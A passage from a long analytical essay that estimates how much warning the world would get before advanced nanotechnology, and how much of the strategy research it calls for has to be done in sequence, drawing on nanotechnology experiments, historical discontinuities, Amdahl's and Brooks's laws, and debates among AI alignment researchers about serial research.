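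Snodin knew about the project in 2022. He guessed that well-directed work on advanced nanotechnology received $10–100 million a year, mostly at CBN and at Zyvex, a company in Texas. His prediction held up in the sense that an informed outsider could tell somebody was trying, but not how well the work was going. Six years with few published results would have looked much the same whether the team was ahead of schedule or stuck.

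The team has since made quick progress. In its first experiments with the new microscope, it removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface in 27 of 28 trials, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a summary in a cryonics newsletter. Cowie and colleagues' work with carbon pairs came next. In June 2026, Blue, Morin and colleagues reported work on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating, in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*. At first, when they pressed a molecule carrying a carbon pair against the surface, it left the carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts (54%). In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom instead. That limited them to patterns of about five steps, since at that rate five steps in a row succeed less than once in 20 tries.

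They then redesigned the molecule, replacing the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortening the legs that attach the molecule to its base. The new version pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 trials. A hundred of those trials were at 77 kelvin, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is much easier to maintain than the 4 kelvin of the earlier work. The team removed about ten atoms in sequence, and when a step left a loose atom on the surface, they could go back and remove it. Even after 163 straight successes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, which would spoil most hundred-step sequences unless someone corrected the errors.

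Biostasis, which is written in the hope that such technology will one day repair frozen patients, still lists many things that nobody has done. Each molecule makes one transfer and must then be replaced, because there is no way yet to reload it. Nobody has automated the error correction, run many tools in parallel or built a useful three-dimensional object. No outside laboratory has repeated the work. A device that makes the parts for another device like itself is even further off.

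Drexler prefers another route to APM, the "soft path", which would start with machines made of biological molecules in water and use them to build machines from harder materials. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) report that researchers can fold DNA into boxes, gears and rotors a few nanometres to tens of nanometres across, and make about a trillion copies in one batch. They see the step from tiny structures to large ones as a huge barrier.

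Protein designers have the same difficulty. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of risky science, has started a £50 million programme to make materials with proteins. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a call for proposals that closed in May 2026, the agency planned to divide about £34 million of this among up to nine teams. ARIA's *Universal Fabricators* says that scientists can design a single new protein but cannot yet direct trillions of them to organise into a material that people can see and hold. The programme's proteins would also serve as templates on which materials assemble, not as machines that position molecules one at a time. When Snodin wrote, nobody had used large protein structures to position molecules that way, and he thought doing so might be the first step on the soft path.

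A warning sign is an event showing that a technology is nearer, or advancing faster, than people thought. CBN's results seem to be a mild one. Snodin had doubted that scanning probes were the most promising route, but he also named quick progress with them as the most likely technical surprise. One could reasonably reply that results with a few dozen atoms on cold silicon are almost no evidence about a cheap desktop factory.

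### Technologies that give more or less warning

Some technologies are easier to see coming than others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the prospect of machines far cleverer than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared whole brain emulation with AI. Emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a copy of it as software. It needs microscopes that can image an entire brain, programs that turn the images into a working model, and computers powerful enough to run it. Much of this was missing in 2014, so Bostrom could be fairly confident that nobody would emulate a human brain in the next fifteen years or so. He could not be as confident that AI was that far off, because he thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would hit on the right idea and write the program on an ordinary personal computer.

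The most capable AI systems have in fact needed enormous data centres, which are easy to notice. But Bostrom's judgement about emulation has held up well, and outsiders can still track progress towards it by how much brain tissue researchers have mapped. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, and recordings of activity from about 75,000 of the neurons. By volume, the sample is roughly a five-hundredth of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human brain.

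Simulation is ahead of scanning. In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and partners in Japan announced that they had simulated an entire mouse cortex, with more than nine million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. But they built the model from data about typical cells and connections, because nobody has traced the full wiring of a mouse's cortex.

APM seems to fall between Bostrom's two cases. Like emulation, it has a known list of missing steps, such as reloading the tools and running many of them at once. But a private company with a few hundred staff might complete several of those steps before publishing anything, whereas the large brain maps have come from public consortia that release their data.

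### How often progress jumps

Even a technology with visible precursors could arrive abruptly if the last steps came all at once. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argues that most progress is gradual, which would make an abrupt arrival less likely. AI Impacts has also looked for exceptions to gradual progress.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collected historical cases that looked like sudden leaps, found measures of progress for each, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record was. Suppose a measure that had been rising by 2 a year went from 600 to 800 in the last five years. It made 100 years of progress in 5 years, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend.

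The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, chess programs and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred. Many of those trends were too irregular to show what should have come next. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a hundred years that clearly broke from the earlier pattern.

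On average, a trend had about one such break every thousand years, which would mean a 2% chance of a break over 20 years. That figure is very rough. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, which raises it, but some trends cover long stretches of ancient history in which little happened, which lowers it.

A jump in one measure does not have to surprise people. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) finds that several of the ten events had obvious precursors. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, cut the record crossing time to about a quarter. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but their speed did not count towards the record until they could fly far enough. Intercontinental missiles made a similar jump in 1957. A missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so anyone who compared the trends for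 rockets and aircraft could have predicted the jump.

Advanced nanotechnology may have a threshold of this kind too. One kilogram of machines that met Snodin's standard for consequential APM could double every three days if the machines made only more machinery and had enough materials and power. At that rate, they would reach a million tonnes in about 90 days. Before that growth began, the world's output from such machines might be too small to notice. Tracking error rates and operating speeds might therefore give years of warning, if laboratories published them, whereas tracking tonnes of product would give almost none.

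Two of the ten events were more surprising. One was in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Physicists had understood their theory to rule these out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found one that worked at around that temperature, in 1987 another that worked above 90, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The other surprise was the atomic bomb. Weight for weight, chemical explosives had improved over about a thousand years from about half the power of TNT to about twice. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace suggests several reasons for the jump, including the size of the investment and that people only understood the bomb was possible once it was already worth building on a huge scale. That last reason does not apply to APM, which has been described in print since 1986.

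### What outsiders could infer about the atomic bomb

The bomb is also the best test of Snodin's claim that people would notice if research became secret. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence that uranium atoms can split in January 1939, and physicists around the world wrote roughly a hundred papers on the subject by the end of that year. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to persuade others to keep their results private, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published the most important finding, that each split releases more neutrons, which might split other atoms. During 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold papers of this kind, and the papers stopped appearing in journals.

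In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself. Early in 1942, while serving with the air force near Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing on fission from the leading physicists in the field. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one too.

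Flyorov was right more than three years before Hiroshima. But he was unusually well placed to interpret the silence in the journals, because he worked on this problem and knew who ought to have been writing about it. It is also hard to tell how much difference his letter made, since Soviet spies had been reporting on the British bomb project since 1941 and the Soviet laboratory for the work did not open until 1943. German physicists had access to the same journals and comparable expertise, yet those the British were holding at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, had believed they were ahead and were astonished by the news of Hiroshima in August 1945.

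Less than seven years passed between Hahn and Strassmann's paper and Hiroshima. For the first year or so, anyone who read the journals could follow the science closely. After that, outsiders could work out that a project existed but could learn little about when it would succeed. Outsiders were in much the same position during CBN's years of near-silence.

A sudden silence is also a useful sign of progress only if many groups were publishing before it. Hundreds of groups publish on protein design, so people would probably notice if the best of them stopped publishing. Very few groups have ever published on building things atom by atom with a scanning probe, and if one of them stopped, it might only have lost its funding.

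### No fire alarm

Someone who sees a sign may still do nothing about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about AI in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, only three groups out of eight reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had acted independently, about 98% of the groups would have reported it. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported the smoke only 10% of the time.

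Yudkowsky argues that people in a group hesitate to react to signs of danger because they are afraid of looking foolish. Each person sees that the others are calm and doubts whether reacting would be acceptable. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave when it sounds because everyone knows that everyone else hears it too, so nobody has to be embarrassed about leaving. He expects AI to produce many warning signs, but he thinks each will be open to dispute and none will make everyone agree that it is time to act, as a fire alarm does.

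Yudkowsky argues in the essay that people who plan to wait are assuming they will recognise the moment to act when it comes. He thinks history suggests that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some of the scientists closest to them. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

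The history of AI provides some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on AI risk, lists achievements that people once proposed as signs that human-level AI was close, such as winning at chess and Go or passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. AI systems have now done all of these, but no single one persuaded most people that human-level AI was close.

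In a MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, because enthusiasts had been saying for decades that it was ten years away. That is fair, and nanofactory enthusiasts have a similar record. But this weakens the case for waiting, since a long run of false predictions gives everybody a reason to ignore the next one.

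Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied at greater length in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubts that alarms are so important, because groups often act on disputed dangers without one. Evidence builds up, a few respected people say they are worried, and worry gradually stops being embarrassing. This seems right, but the process can easily take years and use up warning time.

Yudkowsky's argument also applies less strongly to a small research programme than to a large public response. An evacuation needs everybody to move, but strategy research can begin when one funder decides to hire three people, and a funder who has already thought about the subject is more like the student alone in the room. A reader on the website LessWrong suggested another remedy, building something that would serve as an alarm. For nanotechnology, people could agree now on which results would count as signs of progress,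 before anyone has a reputation to protect. Otherwise they would have to settle the question once the results came in, and CBN's papers show how much they could disagree.

### How long people have taken to act on warnings

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects cases in which people were slow to act on a warning, and covers fourteen hazards. The best-known case is asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. Britain introduced its first rules on the dust in 1931 and did not decide to ban white asbestos, the most widely used kind, until 1998. The European Union followed a year later.

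People acted faster on CFCs, the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most of their use in spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut production. The global agreement came 13 years after the first warning but only two years after the discovery of the hole, which was an unusually clear warning by the standards of environmental policy.

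The European Environment Agency gives a reason for such delays besides embarrassment. Prevention usually costs money immediately, and everyone can see who has to pay, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and falls on people who are harder to identify. By the time Deane wrote, manufacturers were already using asbestos in a wide range of products and stood to lose money from any restriction. No such industry exists yet for nanofactories, which should make early action easier, though the companies and governments closest to building them would have a great deal to lose from restrictions.

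These cases are not a fair sample of warnings, because the agency chose hazards that turned out to be real and that people had often handled badly. They therefore cannot show how often people respond promptly or how often warnings are mistaken. The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), tries to address part of this problem in a chapter on false alarms. It reviews 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions and judges that only four were, which suggests that critics use the label too freely. But the 88 cases came from lists of alleged mistakes, so they do not show what share of all warnings are false.

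Deane could also point to sick workers, whereas a sign of advanced nanotechnology would probably be a laboratory result that had harmed nobody. That might well make people slower to respond. The delays in the agency's cases are measured up to a ban or a treaty, and strategy research could start long before either, but it is only useful if somebody acts on it. In the earlier example, warning averaged just under 7 years when the technology arrived within 20 years. If governments then took as long as they did over CFCs, they would reach an agreement about six years after the first nanofactories, even if the strategy research took no time.

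## How much of the work has to be done in sequence?

Hiring more researchers can shorten only part of the time that strategy research takes. Some of the work is parallel, which means that many people can divide it among themselves. Forty analysts can summarise the export laws of forty countries in about the time one analyst needs for one country. Other work is serial, which means that each step uses the result of the one before. Nobody can write inspection rules for nanofactories until somebody has worked out what the inspectors should look for.

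Snodin plans to move a lot of effort into the area if progress picks up. That suits work that people can do in parallel. But if the steps that must be done in sequence take longer than the time between the first signs of faster progress and the technology's arrival, no amount of money will get them done in time.

### The shortest possible time

If a project needs *s* years of serial work and *p* person-years of parallel work, *N* researchers will finish it in *T* years, where

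T = s + p/N

Suppose that strategy research on some technology needs 8 years of serial work and 52 person-years of parallel work:

3 researchers: 8 + 52/3 = about 25 years

30 researchers: 8 + 52/30 = 9.7 years

300 researchers: 8 + 52/300 = 8.2 years

Going from 3 people to 30 saves more than 15 years, while going from 30 to 300 saves a year and a half. With 14 years' warning, nine researchers could start when the signs appear and still finish in time. With 10 years' warning, it would take 26. With 7 years, which was roughly the average warning for an early arrival in the earlier example, no number would be enough, because the serial steps alone take eight years. If the first two years of those steps were already done, six would remain, and 52 researchers could do all the parallel work in the seventh year. Serial work occupies few people at a time, so starting it early could need only a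 small team.

The formula comes from computing, where Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, made the argument behind it in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). If part of a program has to run in order, that part limits how much faster the program can run on a machine with many processors. In the example, 8 of the 60 years of work are serial, so no team can finish more than seven and a half times as fast as one person.

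When applied to people, the formula assumes that the parallel work divides perfectly, and that every new researcher is as good as the first and useful from the first day, although training takes time. It also assumes that nobody does parallel work during the serial steps. If the two can overlap, three people need 20 years instead of 25, and eight people are enough to finish in eight years, but none of these adjustments brings the total below eight.

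In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories challenged another assumption, that the amount of work stays fixed. His laboratory had a machine with 1,024 processors and three programs in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was serial. Amdahl's formula predicts that such programs would run about 110 to 200 times as fast as on one processor, but Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. The speedups were higher because people give a bigger machine a bigger problem, which adds a lot of parallel work and hardly any serial work. Strategy research would probably behave the same way, since 300 researchers would look at more scenarios and more countries than three would. Their answer would be more thorough, but it would still take eight years, which is too long if the answer is needed in seven.

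### Ord's doubts about serial depth

The answer therefore depends on *s*, which nobody has measured for strategy research. Toby Ord discusses this in terms of serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that people must do one after another. In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, he compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey's structure must be in place before work on the next can begin. If avoiding a risk takes a lot of new and deep research, it may be worth starting sooner, because assigning many people to the research at the end would bring diminishing returns.

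But Ord says this is the factor he is "least certain of". He does not know how many years ahead the work would have to start. The examples he knows from the business literature involve a couple of years at most, and he is unsure how the benefit of starting early compares with the danger of working on the wrong problem. He mentions *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's 1975 book on managing software projects, which argues that adding people to a late project makes it later. One of Brooks's reasons is that people have to keep in touch with each other, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people, from 3 pairs among three people to 435 among thirty.

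If the serial part takes two years instead of eight, eleven researchers could do everything in the example within seven years, and waiting would look fairly safe. Two years is probably too low, though. A software company usually knows roughly what the finished program should do, whereas people starting on nanotechnology strategy would spend part of their time working out which questions to answer.

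### Soares's model

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, have given much longer estimates. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks 1,800 people over ten years would be more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Researchers can work on all four at once, but they can't finish any of them sooner.

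Suppose that dangerous AI is 26 years away. If the serial work starts at once, it will finish with a year to spare. If something brings the AI forward by two years, the serial work will finish a year too late, even if whatever caused the speed-up also completed all 900 years of parallel research. Soares was answering AI researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable by arguing that it helps alignment even more. He thinks their work mostly advances the parallel research and leaves less time for the serial work.

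Losing two years is fatal here only because the chain takes 25 years, which is more than 24 but less than 26. Nobody knows its length that precisely, and Soares would presumably agree, since he says his real view is more complex. If the chain were equally likely to take anything from 5 to 45 years, having 24 years instead of 26 would raise the chance of failure from 47.5% to 52.5%. Five percentage points is a serious loss when human survival is at stake, but one could weigh it against other things, including a large amount of finished parallel research.

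Soares thinks theoretical work requires long chains of sequential steps. He considers observing how existing AI systems behave fairly parallel, because many people can do it at once. Theory is more serial because it needs the right concepts, and he doubts that anyone gets something like general relativity without a researcher withdrawing for several years to rework the ideas. He also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, which are replaced when a new generation learns the technical tools while still young enough to see the problem differently. If a field has to go through this three times, even 25 years seems fast to him, and a five-year rush will not be enough, however important the field has become.

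He adds that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times the size does not finish in a quarter of the time. Each new person who can lead research starts on a new direction. Good assistants might double one leader's speed, but a second leader hardly helps the first. If every direction would take 30 years to succeed, the answer comes 30 years after the first person started, no matter how many join later.

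Soares admits that the directions differ in length, so extra people help somewhat. Suppose each takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. One researcher would need 30 years on average, and the fastest of four would need 24. If their efforts added up perfectly, four researchers would need seven and a half years.

A small field may also be a poor guide to a large one. A commenter with experience in universities guessed that only one in 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would get on well enough and share enough of an outlook to make each other more productive. At one in 200, a group of ten researchers would probably not include any such pair. Three hundred researchers form nearly 45,000 pairs, and more than 200 of those would work well together if the researchers could find each other.

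### Objections to long chains

The claim that safety research is unusually serial is older than Soares's model. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013; "FAI" is friendly AI) that building unsafe AI probably "parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research" than building safe AI. He concluded that slower economic growth might be good news, because it would leave more years for the serial part. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai gave an example in which unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and people start at 10 units a year. It arrives after 100 years if effort stays constant, and after about 35 if effort grows by 5% a year.

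Katja Grace replied, in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, that growth should help serial work. If the population stays about the same, a richer economy lets each person get more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several, each starting out ignorant. This usefully corrects the formula, because *s* is the time the steps take at a given speed of working. Better tools reduce it, although hiring does not, and AI that does research might reduce it a great deal. People who have thought about Soares's problem have also made more modest suggestions, such as giving a theorist expert tutors and paying somebody else to cook and mow the lawn.

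Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has been the best-known sceptic. In Yudkowsky's comment thread he listed five claims that the argument about growth depends on, including that serial depth is the main difficulty in making AI safe, and gave none of them more than a 50% chance. He also compared the problem to a dam that is safe only if engineers understand it before they build it. He thought it ridiculous that adding engineers would leave the dam less well understood.

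Soares had named Christiano and Yudkowsky as two researchers whose programmes don't help each other. But in the interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano said that the experiments of two groups at OpenAI had become more alike over about a year. One group was working on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the other on amplification, in which AI helpers extend what a human supervisor can check. He said the gap between OpenAI and its rival DeepMind had narrowed in that time too. This is some evidence that separate research directions can merge, though nobody knows whether the merged direction is the right one.

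In another part of the interview, which Rob Bensinger posted in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (2019), Christiano said that speeding up all AI work by the same proportion would be roughly neutral in the long term. He also said he would gladly accept a field twice as large if half its members cared about the long-term future, even though this would leave less time for alignment. An answer in the online discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* takes this to mean that he rejects the idea that safety research is harder to divide up. Christiano does not quite say so, but someone who believed alignment required 25 years of sequential work could hardly accept that trade.

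Christiano also expects most chains of sequential work to be short. He said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019) that if one made up algorithm problems at random, many would be impossible, many of the possible ones would take a year of effort, and many of the rest would take 10 or 100 years. He thinks a cleanly stated problem rarely looks very hard after people have worked on it for ten years. Strategy questions are not cleanly stated, and he thinks messy problems are more likely to take a lot of effort. But he describes much of that effort as "a bunch of stuff you have to do", and people can often divide up work of that kind.

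Another objection, from a commenter on LessWrong, is that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theoretical science, which may be the most serial human activities. Engineering is much easier to divide, as rapid wartime advances suggest. The Manhattan Project, for instance, tried several ways of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work. Somebody replied that nobody can yet give engineers a specification for alignment, but that once somebody can, a huge number of them could work in parallel. If so, most of the serial work comes at the beginning, which is where a small early effort would go.

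The same commenter raised a more awkward problem. Giving priority to serial work makes sense only if people can tell which work is serial, and they may not know until they have done some of the parallel work. For example, a survey of forty countries' export laws might show that an existing treaty already covers nanofactories, which would remove several steps from the chain. An early programme that did only theory could therefore spend years on unnecessary steps.

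### Duplicated effort

Economists have studied a related limit on the value of extra researchers, the "stepping on toes" effect, in which people doing research at the same time repeat some of each other's work. Suppose output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average power of about 0.2. At that value, twice as many researchers produce about 15% more, and ten times as many produce about 58% more.

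This would make a late surge much less effective. Suppose three researchers still need 25 years for the project in the earlier example, but extra people add output at this lower rate. Thirty researchers would then need about 19 years instead of 9.7, and 300 would need about 15 instead of 8.2. Even 300 people would therefore be too few with 14 years' warning, whereas nine were enough when the parallel work divided perfectly.

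The true effect on a new field is probably smaller. The estimates come from research on the growth of whole economies, where many people are already working, and a field with three people studying nanofactories is much less crowded. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research by labour, the measure closest to counting researchers. Some of the low return may also come from the serial steps themselves, in which case adding the effect to a formula that already includes *s* counts the same obstacle twice.

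### A chain for nanotechnology strategy

Snodin, in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, thinks that the work is "probably at least a bit sequential", partly because it may take time to lay the conceptual foundations of a new topic. He feels very uncertain about this and does not list the steps. The following chain is only an illustration, with invented durations that add up to the eight serial years used above:

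1. Define the technology (1 year).
2. Map its effects (2 years).
3. Find which considerations decide policy (2 years).
4. Compare interventions (1 year).
5. Draft proposals and test them (2 years).

Mapping the effects depends less on the definition than one might expect. Umbrello and Baum published their map of APM's effects in 2018, four years before Snodin proposed studying the wider category of advanced nanotechnology. Since he thinks other technologies in the category might have the same strategic implications, most of the map may still be usable. In one project he suggests, researchers would first choose the effects they most want to forecast, then work out what capabilities machines would need to cause them, and then estimate when such machines might exist.

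Most of the mapping can also be done in parallel. Umbrello and Baum's sum has six named terms, from material wealth to space travel, and six teams could take one each. How the sectors affect each other, which Umbrello and Baum left out, can't be studied properly until the separate analyses exist. For instance, cheaper computers could lead to more capable AI sooner and so change the military situation.

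Finding the considerations that decide policy looks like the part that most needs to be done in sequence. Somebody has to think about the whole problem and notice, for example, that a great deal depends on whether designers can restrict what the first nanofactories make. This is closer to the theoretical work Soares describes than to a survey, and five teams working on the same problem might mostly repeat each other. It is also the step whose length is hardest to estimate, since a good idea of this kind could take an afternoon or ten years.

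Comparing interventions need not wait until the deciding consideration has been found. Snodin suggests asking what people would do if they knew that the technology was coming in 2032. Answering that means comparing actions directly, and would produce a plan to keep in reserve. If the deciding consideration is probably one of three, a funder could also save time by paying three teams to each assume a different one and start comparing interventions and drafting proposals as soon as the map is ready. The chain would then take six years instead of eight, but the funder would pay for the last two steps three times. This would be impractical with thirty candidates.

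Some steps depend on facts that strategy researchers cannot produce. They have to wait for chemists and engineers, for instance, to find out which scarce ingredients the first machines need. The same difficulty has come up in AI research. One of Soares's commenters noted that people could make little sense of what small, simple image-recognition networks had learned, but could mostly interpret larger ones trained on more varied pictures. Starting before the larger networks existed would not have helped much. Rozendal and colleagues put work that supplies strategists with the facts they need in a separate category, "informing research". Where that work has to wait for the technology, the strategy research that depends on it has to wait too.

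Testing proposals has to be done in sequence for a different reason. Officials have to read a draft, object to it and try it out, and governments have to negotiate. Adding analysts doesn't make any of this much faster. Yet few officials will spend two years on a technology they believe is 80 years away, so testing would probably have to wait for visible progress even if researchers had done everything else.

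In the example, a few people who started early could finish the first three steps, given enough time. That would leave three years of serial work after the signs appear, and 13 researchers could finish everything within seven years, even if nobody had started the 52 person-years of parallel work.

Early researchers would have to do this work well, however. Snodin warns that they might develop poor concepts and do lasting damage to the field. If Soares is right that replacing bad concepts can take a new generation, a careless early start could make the sequence of work longer than if nobody had started early.

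## How long does it take to bring researchers up to speed?

The calculations about serial work assumed that new researchers are useful from their first day. But somebody has to find and train them, and ramp-up time is how long this takes. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin mentions it only in passing, as the time people need "to get up to speed and start making contributions".

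Recruiting takes up part of the ramp-up time, since good candidates usually have jobs, and academics may have grants that tie them to other work for years. Recruits then have to learn the subject, and experienced people have to spend time teaching them instead of doing research. Money speeds up recruiting a good deal, but it helps much less with teaching if only a few people know the subject.

The reading on nanotechnology strategy is short. Rethink Priorities' database for newcomers has just over 40 articles, which someone could read in a month at two a day. It takes far longer to learn enough chemistry to judge whether a result like CBN's matters, and enough about arms control to judge whether a treaty would work. Snodin thinks the work would suit people with doctorates in the relevant sciences, and people who have done strategy research on other subjects, such as AI. Few people have both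 backgrounds. Snodin's doctorate in DNA nanotechnology made him about as well prepared as any newcomer could be, and he had still put in about nine months of full-time work by the time he published his first overview.

### Brooks's law

Brooks's law is Fred Brooks's rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason he gives in *The Mythical Man-Month* is training, since each worker has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. The Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) points out that some of this knowledge exists only in the heads of people already on the project. Every newcomer therefore takes effort away from the project at first, in return for a benefit later.

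Suppose a new strategy researcher produces nothing for two years and takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. By the end of training, the project has lost half a year of the colleague's work, and the newcomer needs another half-year to make up for it. Anyone hired less than two and a half years before the deadline sets the project back. With seven years of warning, hiring is worthwhile only in the first four and a half. Most newcomers do something useful before they finish training, so the real cut-off would probably be later.

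The evidence for Brooks's law is mixed. QSM, a company that sells software-estimation tools, checked the law against its own records in *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law*. Large projects with big teams did not take notably longer than average, but they suffered mainly in cost and quality. Extra staff helped small projects slightly. A critic in *Communications of the ACM* thinks the law describes only bad management, because a manager can avoid the problem by reorganising the work as the team grows.

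This is mildly good news for anyone who hopes to hire late, but a loss of quality may matter more in strategy research than in software. Users soon notice when a program crashes, but it may take years for anyone to find out that hurried analysts gave a government bad advice about nanofactories.

### The burden of knowledge

Training may also be getting longer. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* (2008) that as knowledge builds up, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying longer or by learning a narrower subject and working in teams.

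Jones used American patent records from 1975 to 1999 and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors on a public-records website. The average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. The inventors whose ages he could find were not a random sample, but the trends in teamwork and specialisation also appear in the full records. He found in other work that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their best-known work rose by six years over the twentieth century (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention*, 2011).

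More surprisingly, Jones found that inventors in difficult fields do not start later than inventors in easy ones. In 31 of 36 technical categories, the average age at first patent was 29, though he counted only first patents between the ages of 25 and 35, which limits how far the averages could differ. Team size does vary, from 1.41 people per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. His explanation is that people will only put up with so much education for a given income, so in a field with more to know, each person learns a smaller part of it.

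If strategy research works the same way, a nanotechnology group would need a chemist, an economist and somebody who understands weapons inspections, and none of them could do the others' work. A group of three could then lose a whole specialism when one person leaves. But established specialists have already completed the years of training that Jones measured, so their ramp-up time depends on how well they do when they change subject.

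### The pivot penalty

The best direct evidence comes from *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, including Jones, 2025), a study in *Nature*. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. The study covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, a summary of the journal's editorial about it.

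An earlier version with almost the same data, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), explains how the team measured distance. They counted how often a paper cites each journal, did the same for everything its author had published in the previous three years, and compared the two lists:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here *a* is the list for the new paper and *b* is the list for the earlier work. The pivot is 0 if the two draw on the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no journals in common. For example, if a chemist's earlier papers drew equally on two journals, and her new paper draws equally on one of those and a third journal, the pivot is 0.5. The median pivot for ordinary papers in 2020 was 0.60.

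The team called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, and papers with the largest pivots 2.2%. Some of that gap could arise because different sorts of people make large pivots, so the team also compared each scientist's papers with one another. A scientist's papers with the smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the rest of that scientist's work, and those with the largest pivots were 1.8 points less likely. For someone who averages 5%, that means hit rates of 7.1% and 3.2%. At those rates, about 220 newcomers would produce as many hits as 100 people working on their own subject.

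A scientist might also change subject because the old work was going badly, which would make the move look more harmful than it was. To test for this, Hill and colleagues looked at 13,456 retracted papers and at researchers who had cited one of them but had not co-written it. After the retraction, these researchers moved further from their earlier work than similar researchers did, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among those who had cited the retracted paper more than once, it fell by 0.7 points. This makes it more likely that changing subject causes some of the harm, though losing a result they had relied on could have harmed their work even if they had not moved.

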